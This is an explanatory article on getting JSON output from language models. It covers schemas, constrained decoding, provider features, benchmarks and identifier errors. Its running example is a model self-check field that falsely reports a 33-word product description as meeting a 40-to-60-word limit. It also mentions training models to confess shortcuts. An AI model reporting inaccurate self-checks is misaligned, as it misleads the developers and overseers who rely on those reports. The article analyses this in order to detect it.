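# Structured JSON output from language models: schema adherence, self-check fields and whether the reported checks can be trusted

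## What a structured response contains and what its checks claim

Structured output is a response from a language model that must follow a stated data format. By default, a language model answers in prose, which is awkward for a program that has to pull out a product number and store it. Developers therefore ask for the answer as a set of named fields, usually in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that nearly every programming language can read.

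Many of these requests ask for more than a content field, which holds the text the user wants. The developer may also want an identifier for the record the text belongs to, a reasoning field in which the model writes out its working, and several self-check fields, in which the model states whether its own output meets particular requirements. Self-check fields are odd in a data format because they contain claims about the rest of the object, written by the same model that produced it.

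### JSON and JSON Schema

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, defines a small grammar. A value is a string in quotation marks, a number, `true`, `false`, `null`, an array (an ordered list in square brackets) or an object. An object is a set of name/value pairs in curly brackets, with a colon after each name and a comma between pairs. `true` must be in lower case, and a number may not begin with an extra zero. A program can parse text that follows the grammar, which means turning it into data.

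The JSON grammar does not specify which names appear in an object. JSON Schema is a standard way to specify which fields an object must have and what type, range or pattern each value must fit. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the specification, describes a schema as a list of rules for accepting or rejecting any JSON document. For example, the keyword `required` takes a list of names and rejects any object that lacks one of them.

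The draft requires a validator, the program that accepts or rejects a document, to base its decision only on the schema and the document. When a validator checks that a string looks like an email address, the draft does not expect it to send a message to find out whether the mailbox exists.

For years developers used schemas only to check existing documents. A post from JSON Schema (2025) describes using a schema to guide a model as it generates output. The post was written by .txt, a company that sells software for this purpose. The usual method, constrained decoding, blocks any continuation that would break the schema.

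### A product description with three checks

Suppose a shop wants a description of a kettle. The description must run to between 40 and 60 words, mention the price and avoid the word "best". These requirements on the content are its constraints. The developer writes a schema with six required fields: an `id` made of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits; two strings, `reasoning` and `content`; and three fields that accept only `true` or `false`. The model returns this:

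```json
{
  "id": "KET-0417",
  "reasoning": "Shoppers will want the capacity, the kinds of stove it suits and the price. I will keep the tone plain and aim for about 50 words.",
  "length_40_to_60": true,
  "mentions_price": true,
  "avoids_best": true,
  "content": "This enamel kettle holds two litres and boils quickly on gas or induction. The wooden handle stays cool, the wide lid makes cleaning easy, and the whole thing costs £38 with free delivery."
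}
```

The description has 33 words, but the model marked `length_40_to_60` as true. This is a false pass, a self-check field that lists an unmet constraint as met. The other two checks are correct. A response like this one raises four questions, which have to be answered from different sources.

| Question | What settles it | The kettle response |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output parse? | A JSON parser | Yes |
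| Does it fit the schema? | A validator with the schema | Yes |
| Does the content meet the constraints? | Here, a few lines of code that read `content` | No, it is seven words short |
| Are the reported checks true? | A comparison of each check with that result | No, one of the three is false |

The shop's software could store this response without raising an error. A response adheres to a schema if it parses and fits the schema, but its values may still be false. The benchmark in *The Constraint Tax* (2026) scores schema validity and answer correctness separately, because a production parser registers only whether it can use the object. OpenAI's guide to its schema feature, *Structured Outputs*, promises that the model will not omit a required key, but warns that the outputs "can still contain mistakes". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise says that a schema fixes the shape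 of a response but not its intent.

The validator can check that the identifier `KET-0417` matches the pattern, but not whether the shop sells anything under that number, because neither the schema nor the response contains that information.

A stricter schema could catch the short description. JSON Schema has no keyword for counting words, but with some effort a developer could write a text pattern that accepts only strings of 40 to 60 words. No pattern can establish that the handle stays cool. JSON Schema is also weak at checking relations between fields. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes tests for records of decisions, including a test that any evidence a rule depends on also appears in the record's list of evidence. Most of its tests of this kind run in Python, because JSON Schema does not express references between parts of a document.

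Ordinary code can easily check the kettle's constraints by splitting `content` at the spaces, counting the pieces, and searching for the price and the forbidden word. *IFHierBench* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following, attaches similar one-line tests to individual parts of a JSON object. In its running example, the headline must contain "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters, and there must be exactly three bullet points of at most 15 words each. If the program cannot parse the response down to a field, every test beneath that field fails, so no test runs on the wrong text.

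A length count depends on what is counted. In *Logical AI OS*, a study of explicit requests such as length limits and forbidden words, Yuan (2026) had to correct a checker that had counted punctuation toward length. In the kettle example, though, no reasonable way of counting would make up the seven missing words. Yuan also found that small models were unreliable when they reported whether they had followed explicit requests like these.

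Suppose the shop's program skips the counting and publishes any response whose three checks are true. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a work on verifying what AI agents have done, describes this mistake formally. A function *f* reads a value from the subject of the check, *s*, and a criterion *Q* accepts or rejects that value, so the outcome is *Q*(*f*(*s*)). The paper calls a check "self-attested" when the subject itself can set the value that *f* reads, whether or not it has the property in question. A subject that lacks the property can therefore pass the check by supplying a value that *Q* accepts.

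In the shop's program, *f* reads the field `length_40_to_60`, which the model fills in itself. A stricter criterion would not help, because the model would still supply the value being checked. The fix is to replace *f* with a function that counts the words in `content`. The model still writes the content, but it can then get a count of 45 only by writing 45 words.

### Plans and reports

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It does not go back to change earlier tokens, so the model writes each field with the earlier fields as input and before the later ones exist.

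The order of fields therefore matters to the model, although it doesn't matter in JSON itself. Bray defines an object as an unordered collection, so a program that receives the kettle response should treat it the same way whether `content` comes first or last, but the two orders give the model different tasks. OpenAI generates fields in the order the schema lists them, and according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, the Gemini models do the same from version 2.5 onward. Whoever writes the schema therefore decides which values the model has already generated when it fills in each field. In a mathematics tutor example from OpenAI's guide, a list of `steps` for solving 8x + 7 = -23 comes before `final_answer`.

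In the kettle response, the checks come before `content`, so the model set `length_40_to_60` to `true` before writing any of the description. That value can only be a plan, not an observation. It may be a useful plan, since it is in the model's context while the model writes the description. If the developer moves the three checks below `content`, their values can report on a finished description. However, nothing forces the model to inspect that description, and `true` may simply be the most probable token.

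A report comes too late to change the text it describes. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) get around this in *Attentive Reasoning Queries* by letting the model rewrite the text. They designed JSON templates for customer-service agents, and the template for replies contains a list called `revisions`. Each entry holds a number and a draft under `content`, followed by the model's judgements of that draft: the instructions it thinks it followed and broke, a true/false field called `followed_all_instructions`, and `further_revisions_required`. If that last value is true, the model adds another entry, up to a limit of five, and the customer receives the final draft.

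The same questions can guide a draft and then check it. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) gives the model a list of questions before it writes, as an "advisory plan" that the user's own words override. After the model writes a draft, code counts its words, sentences and items, and then a separate model call answers the same questions about the draft.

A check above the content field can still report on a draft if the model has already written one somewhere else. *TAB-PO* (2026) describes a prompt with a checklist that the model must run, within a single response, before it gives its final answer. If the model has already drafted its records in its working, it can check that draft, and the result also applies to the final answer as long as the model copies the draft unchanged. If there is no draft, the checklist is only a plan. Reasoning models write out their working before the visible response,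 so a check at the top of an object may be based on a draft that the reader of the JSON never sees. The kettle's `reasoning` field contains no draft, only the aim of "about 50 words".

Bray notes that parsing libraries differ in whether they reveal the order of an object's fields. A team that keeps only the parsed data, without the raw text or the schema, may therefore be unable to tell later whether a stored `true` was a plan or a report.

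### Correct checks and faithful checks

A self-check is correct if what it states about the content is true. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the content.

The second idea comes from research on how models explain themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. It separates this from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a faithful explanation to include every factor that played an important part in causing the output and to describe correctly how those factors worked together. A logically valid explanation can fail this standard because its steps may have nothing to do with what led to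 the conclusion.

The `avoids_best` check is correct in the kettle response. The model may have left out "best" because it had just written that line, or 33 plain words about a kettle might have lacked the word anyway. The object would look identical either way. The opposite combination is also possible: the stated aim of about 50 words may accurately describe what guided the writing, even though the description fell short. Counting words shows whether the length check is correct. Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as altering the stated reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

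### Why developers add self-check fields

One purpose of check fields is to improve the content. Karov and colleagues wanted the model to repeat critical instructions just before it needed them, because models make better use of material near the end of their context. Their experiments scored what the agents did and what they told customers, not whether the check fields were true. That is reasonable for this purpose, because a false check may still have improved the description.

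Filtering, however, depends entirely on the checks being correct. A program that publishes a description when all three checks are true, and requests another attempt when one is false, would publish the 33-word description. If the checks come before the content and there is no earlier draft, the program is filtering descriptions by the model's plan for them rather than by the finished text.

Other developers want a record that someone can consult later. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. It aims to improve monitoring of deployed systems, improve training and increase trust in outputs. The checks in such a record must be correct, as they must be in a filter. If someone also reads the `reasoning` field to learn why the model wrote the description it did,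 that field must be faithful, and neither the schema nor a word count can establish that.

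## How a model is made to follow a schema

The simplest way to get an object like the kettle response is to put the schema into the prompt, perhaps with a sample object, and tell the model to return only JSON. This works with any model and any schema, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will fit the schema. The model may open with a friendly sentence, drop a field or write `"yes"` where the schema wants `true`. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *JSONSchemaBench*, using a small model of one billion parameters and two sample objects in each prompt. The output fitted 90% of a set of schemas for function calls, but only 13% of a set of large schemas from GitHub.

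JSON mode prevents the model from adding a friendly sentence to the JSON. The developer turns it on in the request, and the provider's software ensures that the output parses. JSON mode doesn't check the output against a schema, so `{}` would be an acceptable response to the request for a kettle description. OpenAI still requires developers to ask for JSON in words, and returns an error if "JSON" appears nowhere in the context. Without that instruction, the model may produce spaces and line breaks until it runs out of tokens, because JSON allows any amount of white space between values. OpenAI now recommends its schema feature over JSON mode for models that support both.

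With function calling, the developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model responds with the name of a function and a JSON object of arguments, and the developer's program runs the function. A developer who only wants data can declare a function such as `save_product`, require the model to call it, and read the arguments without running anything.

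Requiring a model to call a function does not by itself guarantee that the arguments match the function's schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking function that needs a whole number of passengers. The model might supply `"two"` or `"2"` unless `strict: true` is set, which guarantees the right type. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes modes that control both whether the model must make a call and whether the call must match its schema. `AUTO` lets the model choose between prose and a call, `VALIDATED` also allows either but requires any call to match its schema, and `ANY` requires a call that matches. In every mode, the model can still supply the wrong number of passengers.

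### Constrained decoding, step by step

Anthropic uses constrained decoding for both strict function calls and JSON responses. This method enforces the schema while the model generates its output. It first converts the schema into a program that determines, from the output so far, what may come next.

Outlines, an open-source program, converts the schema into a regular expression (a text pattern) and then into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and, for each state, a list of the characters that lead to another one. The machine for the kettle's identifier needs nine states. The first three states each allow only a capital letter, the fourth allows only a hyphen, and the next four each allow only a digit. The ninth state marks the end.

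A finite-state machine cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth, so a schema for an organisation chart, in which every employee has a list of further employees, needs a pushdown automaton. This is a finite-state machine with a stack. It adds an entry to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. XGrammar, another open-source program, works this way. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a typical conversion from a schema to the rules that such a machine follows. An object becomes a chain of rules, one field after another; an array becomes a rule that can repeat itself; and alternatives become separate branches.

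The machine reads characters, but the model writes tokens, and one token may hold a quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field name. At each point, the software has to determine which of the many thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary are valid. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) does most of this checking in advance, for tokens whose validity does not depend on the machine's stack, and checks only the remaining tokens during generation.

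Generation then runs in a loop. The software updates the machine with the latest token and computes a mask, a list that marks every token as valid or invalid. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The software sets the probability of each invalid token to zero, scales the others up so that they add to one, and picks a token. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give this rule up to the scaling factor. Written out in full, it is:

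```
p_masked(x) = p(x) · valid(x) / Σ_v [ p(v) · valid(v) ]
```

Here *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for token *x*, given the prompt and the output so far. The function valid(*x*) equals 1 if the token keeps to the schema and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If the loop finishes without being cut off, the object fits the rules the software compiled, which may differ from the schema the developer wrote. The formula doesn't account for whether a value is true.

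### A doubt with nowhere to go

Suppose the shop adds a field called `in_stock`, but the supplier's email in the prompt doesn't make clear whether the item is in stock. After `"in_stock":`, the model gives `"unknown"` a probability of 0.6, `true` 0.3 and `false` 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each value counts as one token.) The schema accepts only `true` or `false`, so the mask removes `"unknown"`. The remaining probabilities add to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 for `true` and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 for `false`.

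The model's most probable answer was that it did not know, yet three times out of four the shop's program receives `true`. Nothing in the object shows that the missing 0.6 of probability was removed. The same can happen with a self-check field. If `length_40_to_60` accepts only `true` or `false`, a model that would otherwise have written "not sure" has to output one of them.

The developer can fix this by adding a way to express doubt to the schema, for instance by allowing `null` or the three values "yes", "no" and "unknown". This only helps with doubts the developer has foreseen. Lijin, in *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence*, imagines a program that extracts data from receipts and receives a picture of an elephant. In free text the model can point out the problem, but a receipt schema has fields only for a shop, a date and a total. OpenAI also warns about inputs unrelated to the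 schema, and suggests telling the model in the prompt what to return for them.

Lijin works for Boundary, a company that makes a parser for free-form responses. The post's main demonstration is weaker than the elephant example. With the schema feature, a model recorded a quantity of 1 for bananas when the receipt showed 0.46. Without the feature, it recorded the quantity correctly. But the schema allowed fractions, so the mask never blocked 0.46. The free-form prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning first, which alone could account for the difference.

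### Valid at every step, in the wrong proportions

Masking has a subtler side effect because the software checks whether an opening can lead to a valid ending, but not how probable that ending is. Suppose the kettle schema has a field `material` that accepts only "cast iron" and "enamel". The model starts with "cast" 60% of the time and "enamel" 40% of the time. After "cast", it would continue with "aluminium" 90% of the time and "iron" 10% of the time. After "enamel", it always closes the string.

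Both openings can lead to an allowed value, so the mask leaves them alone and the model picks "cast" 60% of the time. The mask then blocks "aluminium", and the output says "cast iron". An unconstrained model would write "cast iron" in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of its outputs and "enamel" in 40%. Among the outputs that fit the schema, the share with "cast iron" is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or about 13%. Masking has turned 13% into 60%. (Neither figure has anything to do with what the kettle is made of.)

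Grammar-aligned decoding aims for the 13%. It applies the validity test to the complete output *y* rather than to each token:

```
p_aligned(y) = p(y) · valid(y) / Σ_z [ p(z) · valid(z) ]
```

The sum now runs over all complete outputs *z*. To sample from this distribution one token at a time, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then finish with a valid output. In the example, that chance is 0.1 after "cast" and 1 after "enamel". Computing it for a real object means adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

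One way to avoid computing the sum is to let the model write without a mask, discard every invalid output and try again. The valid outputs then occur in exactly the right proportions. In the example, 46% of attempts succeed, so getting a valid output takes about two attempts on average. With a complicated schema that the model fits only once in ten thousand attempts, it would take about ten thousand.

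Lee and colleagues list three families of less computationally demanding approximations. Adaptive sampling learns from earlier attempts which openings tend to fail and makes them less probable. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a valid output and proposes a series of changes, accepting each with a probability that moves the outputs towards the right proportions in the long run. Sequential Monte Carlo extends several partial outputs in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping others. All three take extra computation. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy that open models lose under format requirements to the prompt rather than the mask.

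### What the providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept a JSON Schema with a request, but each supports a different subset of the standard. The table is based on their developer guides. OpenAI's guide uses GPT-5.6 in its examples, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* uses Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's guide uses Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
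|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed values | Yes | Yes, but capital letters may differ | Yes |
| Text pattern | Yes | Simple patterns | Not listed |
| String length | Not listed | No | Not listed |
| Number range | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of items in an array | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Optional fields | No, but a field may be `null` | Up to 24 | Yes |
| Fields beyond those in the schema | No | No | Yes |
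| Recursion, as in an organisation chart | Yes | No | Yes |

The entry for string length under OpenAI is uncertain because the guide is unclear. Its list of supported string rules contains only patterns and formats such as dates, but the guide also lists the two length keywords, `minLength` and `maxLength`, among the features that fine-tuned models lack, which suggests that some other models support them.

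A developer can have OpenAI or Anthropic enforce the pattern for the kettle's `id`. Google lists no keyword for patterns, so a developer using Google would declare a string, describe the format in words and check the result. A pattern that requires 40 to 60 words is less likely to work, even with Anthropic, which does not support complex repetition counts over large ranges.

Anthropic also departs from the rule that the model writes fields in schema order. Required fields come first, in the order the schema lists them, and optional fields follow. If a developer lists an optional self-check above a required `content` field, the model fills in the check after the content, so the check can't serve as a plan. Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

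The guarantees from both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude safety refusals, which may not fit the schema, and outputs that hit the token limit, which may stop partway through the object. Each provider marks these cases in its response, so a program can detect them. Anthropic's guarantee also excludes capitalization, so the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema lists "Conversation topic 3". This mismatch is harder to notice because the response contains no error message.

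A schema can also be too large. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting. Anthropic stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. It says that each optional field roughly doubles part of the compiled grammar, because the grammar has to cover outputs with and without the field.

### What a schema can and cannot express

Schemas work best on the form of individual values. A schema can require a number, limit a field to a list of values, hold a string to a pattern or a maximum length, and set a minimum number of items for an array. The shop could require `stove_type` to be "gas", "induction" or "electric". It could also list its real product numbers as the only values allowed for `id`, which would stop the model from inventing a number, though it could still pick the number of a different kettle. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 such listed values across the whole schema.

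JSON Schema is weak at expressing relations between fields, so Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, wrote two such rules as Python code. In Verma's pipeline, the model listed the entities in a question and named one as the primary entity. The rules required the primary entity to appear in the list and a separate field to give the correct number of entries.

JSON Schema has keywords for conditions, `if` and `then`. A developer could use them to require that whenever `length_40_to_60` is `true`, `content` matches a pattern of 40 to 60 words. A validator would then reject the kettle response. This works only for constraints that a pattern can capture, and it makes the self-check largely redundant, because the pattern has already counted the words. None of the three providers lists `if` among its supported keywords.

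A schema cannot check a price against the supplier's document or look up a product number. Without a rule like the one above, it also cannot test whether a self-check is true.

### How much of JSON Schema the software supports

The software that enforces a schema may be unable to handle it, even if the schema is valid. Geng and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing six tools on 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub and Kubernetes (a system for running software on many machines). Four of the tools were open-source programs, and the other two were services from OpenAI and Google.

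They distinguished between declared coverage, the share of schemas a tool accepts without an error, and empirical coverage, the share for which it then produces output that a validator accepts. The open-source programs all used the same one-billion-parameter model and had 40 seconds to compile each schema and another 40 to generate the output. The table gives empirical coverage in percent. Easy GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields, medium ones 30 to 100 and hard ones 100 to 500.

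| Tool | Function calls | GitHub easy | GitHub medium | GitHub hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 90 | 65 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 69 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 75 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 29 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | 7 | under 1 | under 1 |

OpenAI's low figures come almost entirely from schemas it refused. It accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but every output for those was valid. XGrammar accepted 69% of the hard schemas but produced a valid output for only 41% of those. A refusal is easier for a developer to handle than an invalid output, because the error arrives before anything enters the database. Outlines mostly timed out.

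Geng and colleagues studied these failures using the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs small schemas with objects that a validator should accept or reject. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid object in 38 of the suite's 45 categories, and Guidance in only one. But Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories, compared with 3 for XGrammar. A tool can report fewer compilation errors by ignoring rules it does not support, and the model's output may then break those rules.

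Enforcing a schema can speed up generation. On the function-call schemas, the unconstrained model took 15.4 milliseconds per token, while Guidance took 6.4 because it fills in some text without running the model for each token. Outlines was slower, at about 30 milliseconds per token after three and a half seconds of compiling.

These results date from January 2025, and the tools have changed since. Google has added support for alternatives, recursion and number ranges, so Gemini's 7% is surely out of date. dottxt, the company behind Outlines, says in *Supported JSON Schema Features* that it supports most of the current standard and returns an error for the rest. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *XGrammar-2* that their program compiles more than six times as fast as earlier tools. It can also switch between structures within one response.

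Constrained decoders still fail on some schemas. *STAGE* (2026), a study of extracting JSON from reports, found that XGrammar could compile 798 of its 851 test schemas; the other 53 used unsupported keywords. *DConstrain* (2026) presents a constrained decoder for diffusion models, which do not have to write from left to right. The decoder could not handle 13.7% of the schemas taken from JSONSchemaBench because they used features it does not support. A limited search for errors in XGrammar, in the same paper, found 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted a complete object that broke the original schema, and a longer search might well find more.

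### Validate and retry

Code can check the output afterwards against any schema rules the software did not enforce during generation. In Verma's pipeline, the prompt contains the schema, and a validator tests the model's response. If the response fails, the program prompts the model again with the error message attached, up to three more times. The error message identifies the rule the response broke, which the model would not see if the program discarded the invalid output and sampled again from the same prompt.

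The developer can put any rule into the validator, including the two that Verma could not write in JSON Schema, a search for the product number in the shop's database, or a word count. The program then accepts only objects that pass all of these tests. However, the model may never produce such an object, and a repaired value may still be wrong.

The *LLM Inference Handbook* from Modular, which makes software for running models, points out that the method works with virtually any model but that every retry uses time and tokens. Verma's pipeline has three steps, so a run needs at least three calls. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 calls per run, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

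Validation also combines well with constrained decoding. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites earlier research in which checking and retrying covered more real schemas than constrained decoding alone. Anthropic's programming libraries use both. If a schema sets a minimum of 100 for a number, the service cannot enforce that rule, so most of the libraries move it into the field's description, where the model can read it, before sending the schema. Some of them then check the response against the original schema. The shop could likewise describe its word limit in the schema and count the words in its own code. It would then send the 33-word description back to the model with an error message instead of putting it on the website.

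## How schema adherence fails, and what goes wrong with identifiers

When an output breaks several rules at once, the error message may name only one of them. Verma studied how often this happens with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, using the three-step pipeline described above. The model gives each entity in a question an identifier, collects facts about those entities, and then writes an answer with a confidence score and the identifiers of the entities that support it. The schema appears only in the prompt. In August 2026 the models worked through general-knowledge questions from the HotpotQA dataset and company-finance questions from the FinanceBench dataset.

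Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed validation. Verma's classifier, a program with fixed rules, assigned each failure to one category:

| Fault | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list of the wrong length | 263 | 23.4% |
| String that breaks its pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| A copy of the schema instead of an object that fits it | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
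| Value outside the allowed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other JSON that does not parse | 1 | 0.1% |

A code fence is a line of three backticks above and below a piece of code. Chat programs use it to display the code neatly, but a JSON parser stops at the first backtick. The prompt included an instruction not to use fences.

Verma removed the fences from these 681 failed outputs, which takes one line of code, and validated what was inside. Only 327, or 48.0%, were valid. Of the other 354, 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke a pattern and one lacked a field. The parser had rejected all of them before the validator could check these rules, so the model received an error message only about bad JSON.

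Claude Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around all 475 of its first attempts. It dropped most of the fences after the first error message and used none from the third attempt on. But it ran out of retries in 24 cases, each time because of a length limit that its first attempt had already broken. In 23 of those cases, it received only one message about the length before its last attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the error message, but did not test whether this helps.

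### One failure rate, several faults

GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed on 13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0% of attempts, which is too close to rank them. GPT-4o-mini mostly broke patterns, Sonnet 4.6 mostly exceeded length limits, and GPT-4o mostly returned a copy of the schema, so the failure rates alone don't show a developer what to fix. The overall rate of 28.2% is even less informative, because Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without Haiku, the rate is 9.3%.

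A failure rate also depends on the schema. Sonnet 4.6 tended to slightly exceed length limits, for example writing 251 to 315 characters in a field limited to 250. When Verma revalidated 178 of its stored outputs with higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10.

A better prompt can look worse if it exposes faults that were previously hidden. When Verma added examples of correct and incorrect formatting to Haiku's prompt, the share of attempts with a fence fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, but recorded length failures rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. The rise came mostly from failures that had previously gone unrecorded because they were inside fences. With those included, the length failure rate was 37.8% before the change and 36.9% after.

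These percentages come from one author's schemas and a fixed set of questions. Constrained decoding would have prevented the code fences, but Anthropic's version would not have enforced the string length limits.

### What the Waterloo benchmark scored

The better-known 75% average comes from a benchmark that did not test the schema features from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the requirements in plain words and asked them to put their output between two markers. In March 2026, the University of Waterloo's news item *Structured outputs only 75% accurate* (2026) presented this as new research alongside a description of those features.

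*StructEval* has 2,035 examples covering 44 tasks and 18 formats. Some tasks ask for a new document and others for a conversion from one format to another. Many of the formats produce something to look at, such as a web page or a diagram. The two groups have different scoring formulas:

```
text formats:    score = 0.2 · syntax + 0.8 · keywords
visual formats:  score = 0.2 · syntax + 0.1 · keywords + 0.7 · visual
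```

The syntax score is 1 if the output parses or renders, and 0 otherwise. The keyword score is the share of expected elements that the output contains, and the visual score is the share of questions about the rendered image that GPT-4.1-mini judges to be answered correctly. A JSON object that parses and has eight of ten expected elements would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. In Jiang and colleagues' example, one expected element is the path `authors[0].name`. The test checks whether that path exists, so any name would pass.

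GPT-4o had the highest average, 76.0, which is the mean of its scores for generating text formats (91.5), converting them (74.0), generating visual formats (65.4) and converting those (73.2). Most models scored above 90% on generating JSON but did badly on TOML, a format for configuration files, and on languages for drawing, such as SVG and Mermaid. The 75% is therefore very weak evidence of how well models produce JSON, and it doesn't measure whether the values in the JSON are true.

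The models are also old. In Verma's experiment, the three GPT-5.6 models failed on only 3.5% to 5.3% of attempts, even though the rules were stricter and not enforced. In *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations*, Yun, Uyehara and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to describe images of cowpea plots in JSON. At most 3.8% of the outputs had syntax errors, and when the prompt contained a schema, every output that parsed had all the fields. But on simulated plots, every model's plant counts were less accurate than always guessing the median, unless the prompt gave away the answer.

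### Malformed, nonexistent and misattached identifiers

A model can also return a sensible identifier that breaks the schema's pattern. Verma's main pattern requires a lower-case letter followed by 2 to 30 lower-case letters, digits or underscores. A GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue` for an entity whose name was a street address. The identifier matches the name, but the validator rejected it because it starts with a digit. The model could have written `building_888_7th_avenue` or `address_888_7th_avenue`, and the task gives no reason to prefer either. Two runs could therefore produce different valid identifiers for the same building, and a program that joined their results would count it twice.

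Verma then allowed identifiers to begin with a digit and reran two of the GPT-5.6 models. Identifiers rejected for a leading digit fell from four to none, but those over the 31-character limit rose from four to ten. The counts are too small to show that the new pattern caused longer identifiers. "Broke the pattern" is a poor description of a fault because the pattern had separate rules for characters and length, and Verma changed only the character rule.

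The prompt left out one rule. The validator tested each supporting identifier in the final answer against the pattern, but the schema in the prompt described these identifiers only as strings. Four attempts failed for this reason. Three of them came from one GPT-4o-mini answer, which ran out of retries even though every error message gave the required pattern.

Under the schema, each fact should refer to an entity from the first step, but the pipeline's validator checks only the identifier's pattern, not whether it matches one of those entities. In a question about `manchester_united`, a fact filed under `manchester_city` would pass, and so would one filed under the misspelling `manchester_untied`.

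Suppose the right product number in the kettle example is `KET-0417`. The model could get it wrong in three ways, and a different set of tools catches each one.

| Fault | Example | Pattern | List of allowed values | Database lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | `KET-417` | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Nonexistent | `KET-0471` | Misses it | Catches it, if the list is up to date | Catches it |
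| Misattached: a real number for another kettle | `KET-0392` | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the program compares the record with the content |

Enforcing a list of allowed values with constrained decoding can make wrong identifiers harder to find. If the model is about to write the nonexistent `KET-0471`, the mask makes it choose a number on the list instead, which may belong to another kettle. A lookup would have caught `KET-0471`, but it won't catch the replacement because that number exists. To catch a misattached number, the program has to fetch the record and compare another field, such as the price or capacity, with the description.

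The same limit applies when a model calls a function, or "tool", by name. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking every call against a registry of real tools and their declared arguments before the program runs it. This catches invented tools and undeclared arguments, but not arguments borrowed from elsewhere that fit the schema. Combining tools from several servers caused further errors, partly because some tools shared a name. The paper counts 154 errors in that setting, some from leading models that had made none with a single registry.

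A program could catch many nonexistent identifiers by looking them up. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 9,595 coding-agent calls that rested on a false assumption. More than 85% of the assumptions concerned files or Python names. When an agent recovered, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to make a call that matched reality. In 30.3% of episodes, the agent never retried.

Models invent far fewer identifiers when they look them up first. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), coding assistants had to download recently created software repositories, given only a short name. Four models searched the web in 59% to 99% of runs and invented a repository in 1.5% to 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and invented none in 155 runs. The paper describes the risk that an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent. The invented identifier then leads to a real record, so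 a lookup that tests only for existence would accept it.

### Copying identifiers and matching records

A model can also miscopy an identifier that appears in its input. If it copies each identifier correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it copies a list of *N* correctly with probability *q*^*N*. At *q* = 0.999, this probability is about 90% for 100 identifiers and 61% for 500.

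*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on copying lists of 28-digit numbers into Python code. With 100 numbers, 41% of runs copied every number correctly, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers did. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers every time but never got beyond 271 of 500.

This result is a good reason not to have a model reproduce a long list, but only weak evidence that it will miscopy a single identifier such as `KET-0417`. The best scores for 500 numbers cluster at a little over half, which suggests that something cut the output short. More than half of the runs with 500 numbers contained none of them, so the typical failure was not a miscopied digit.

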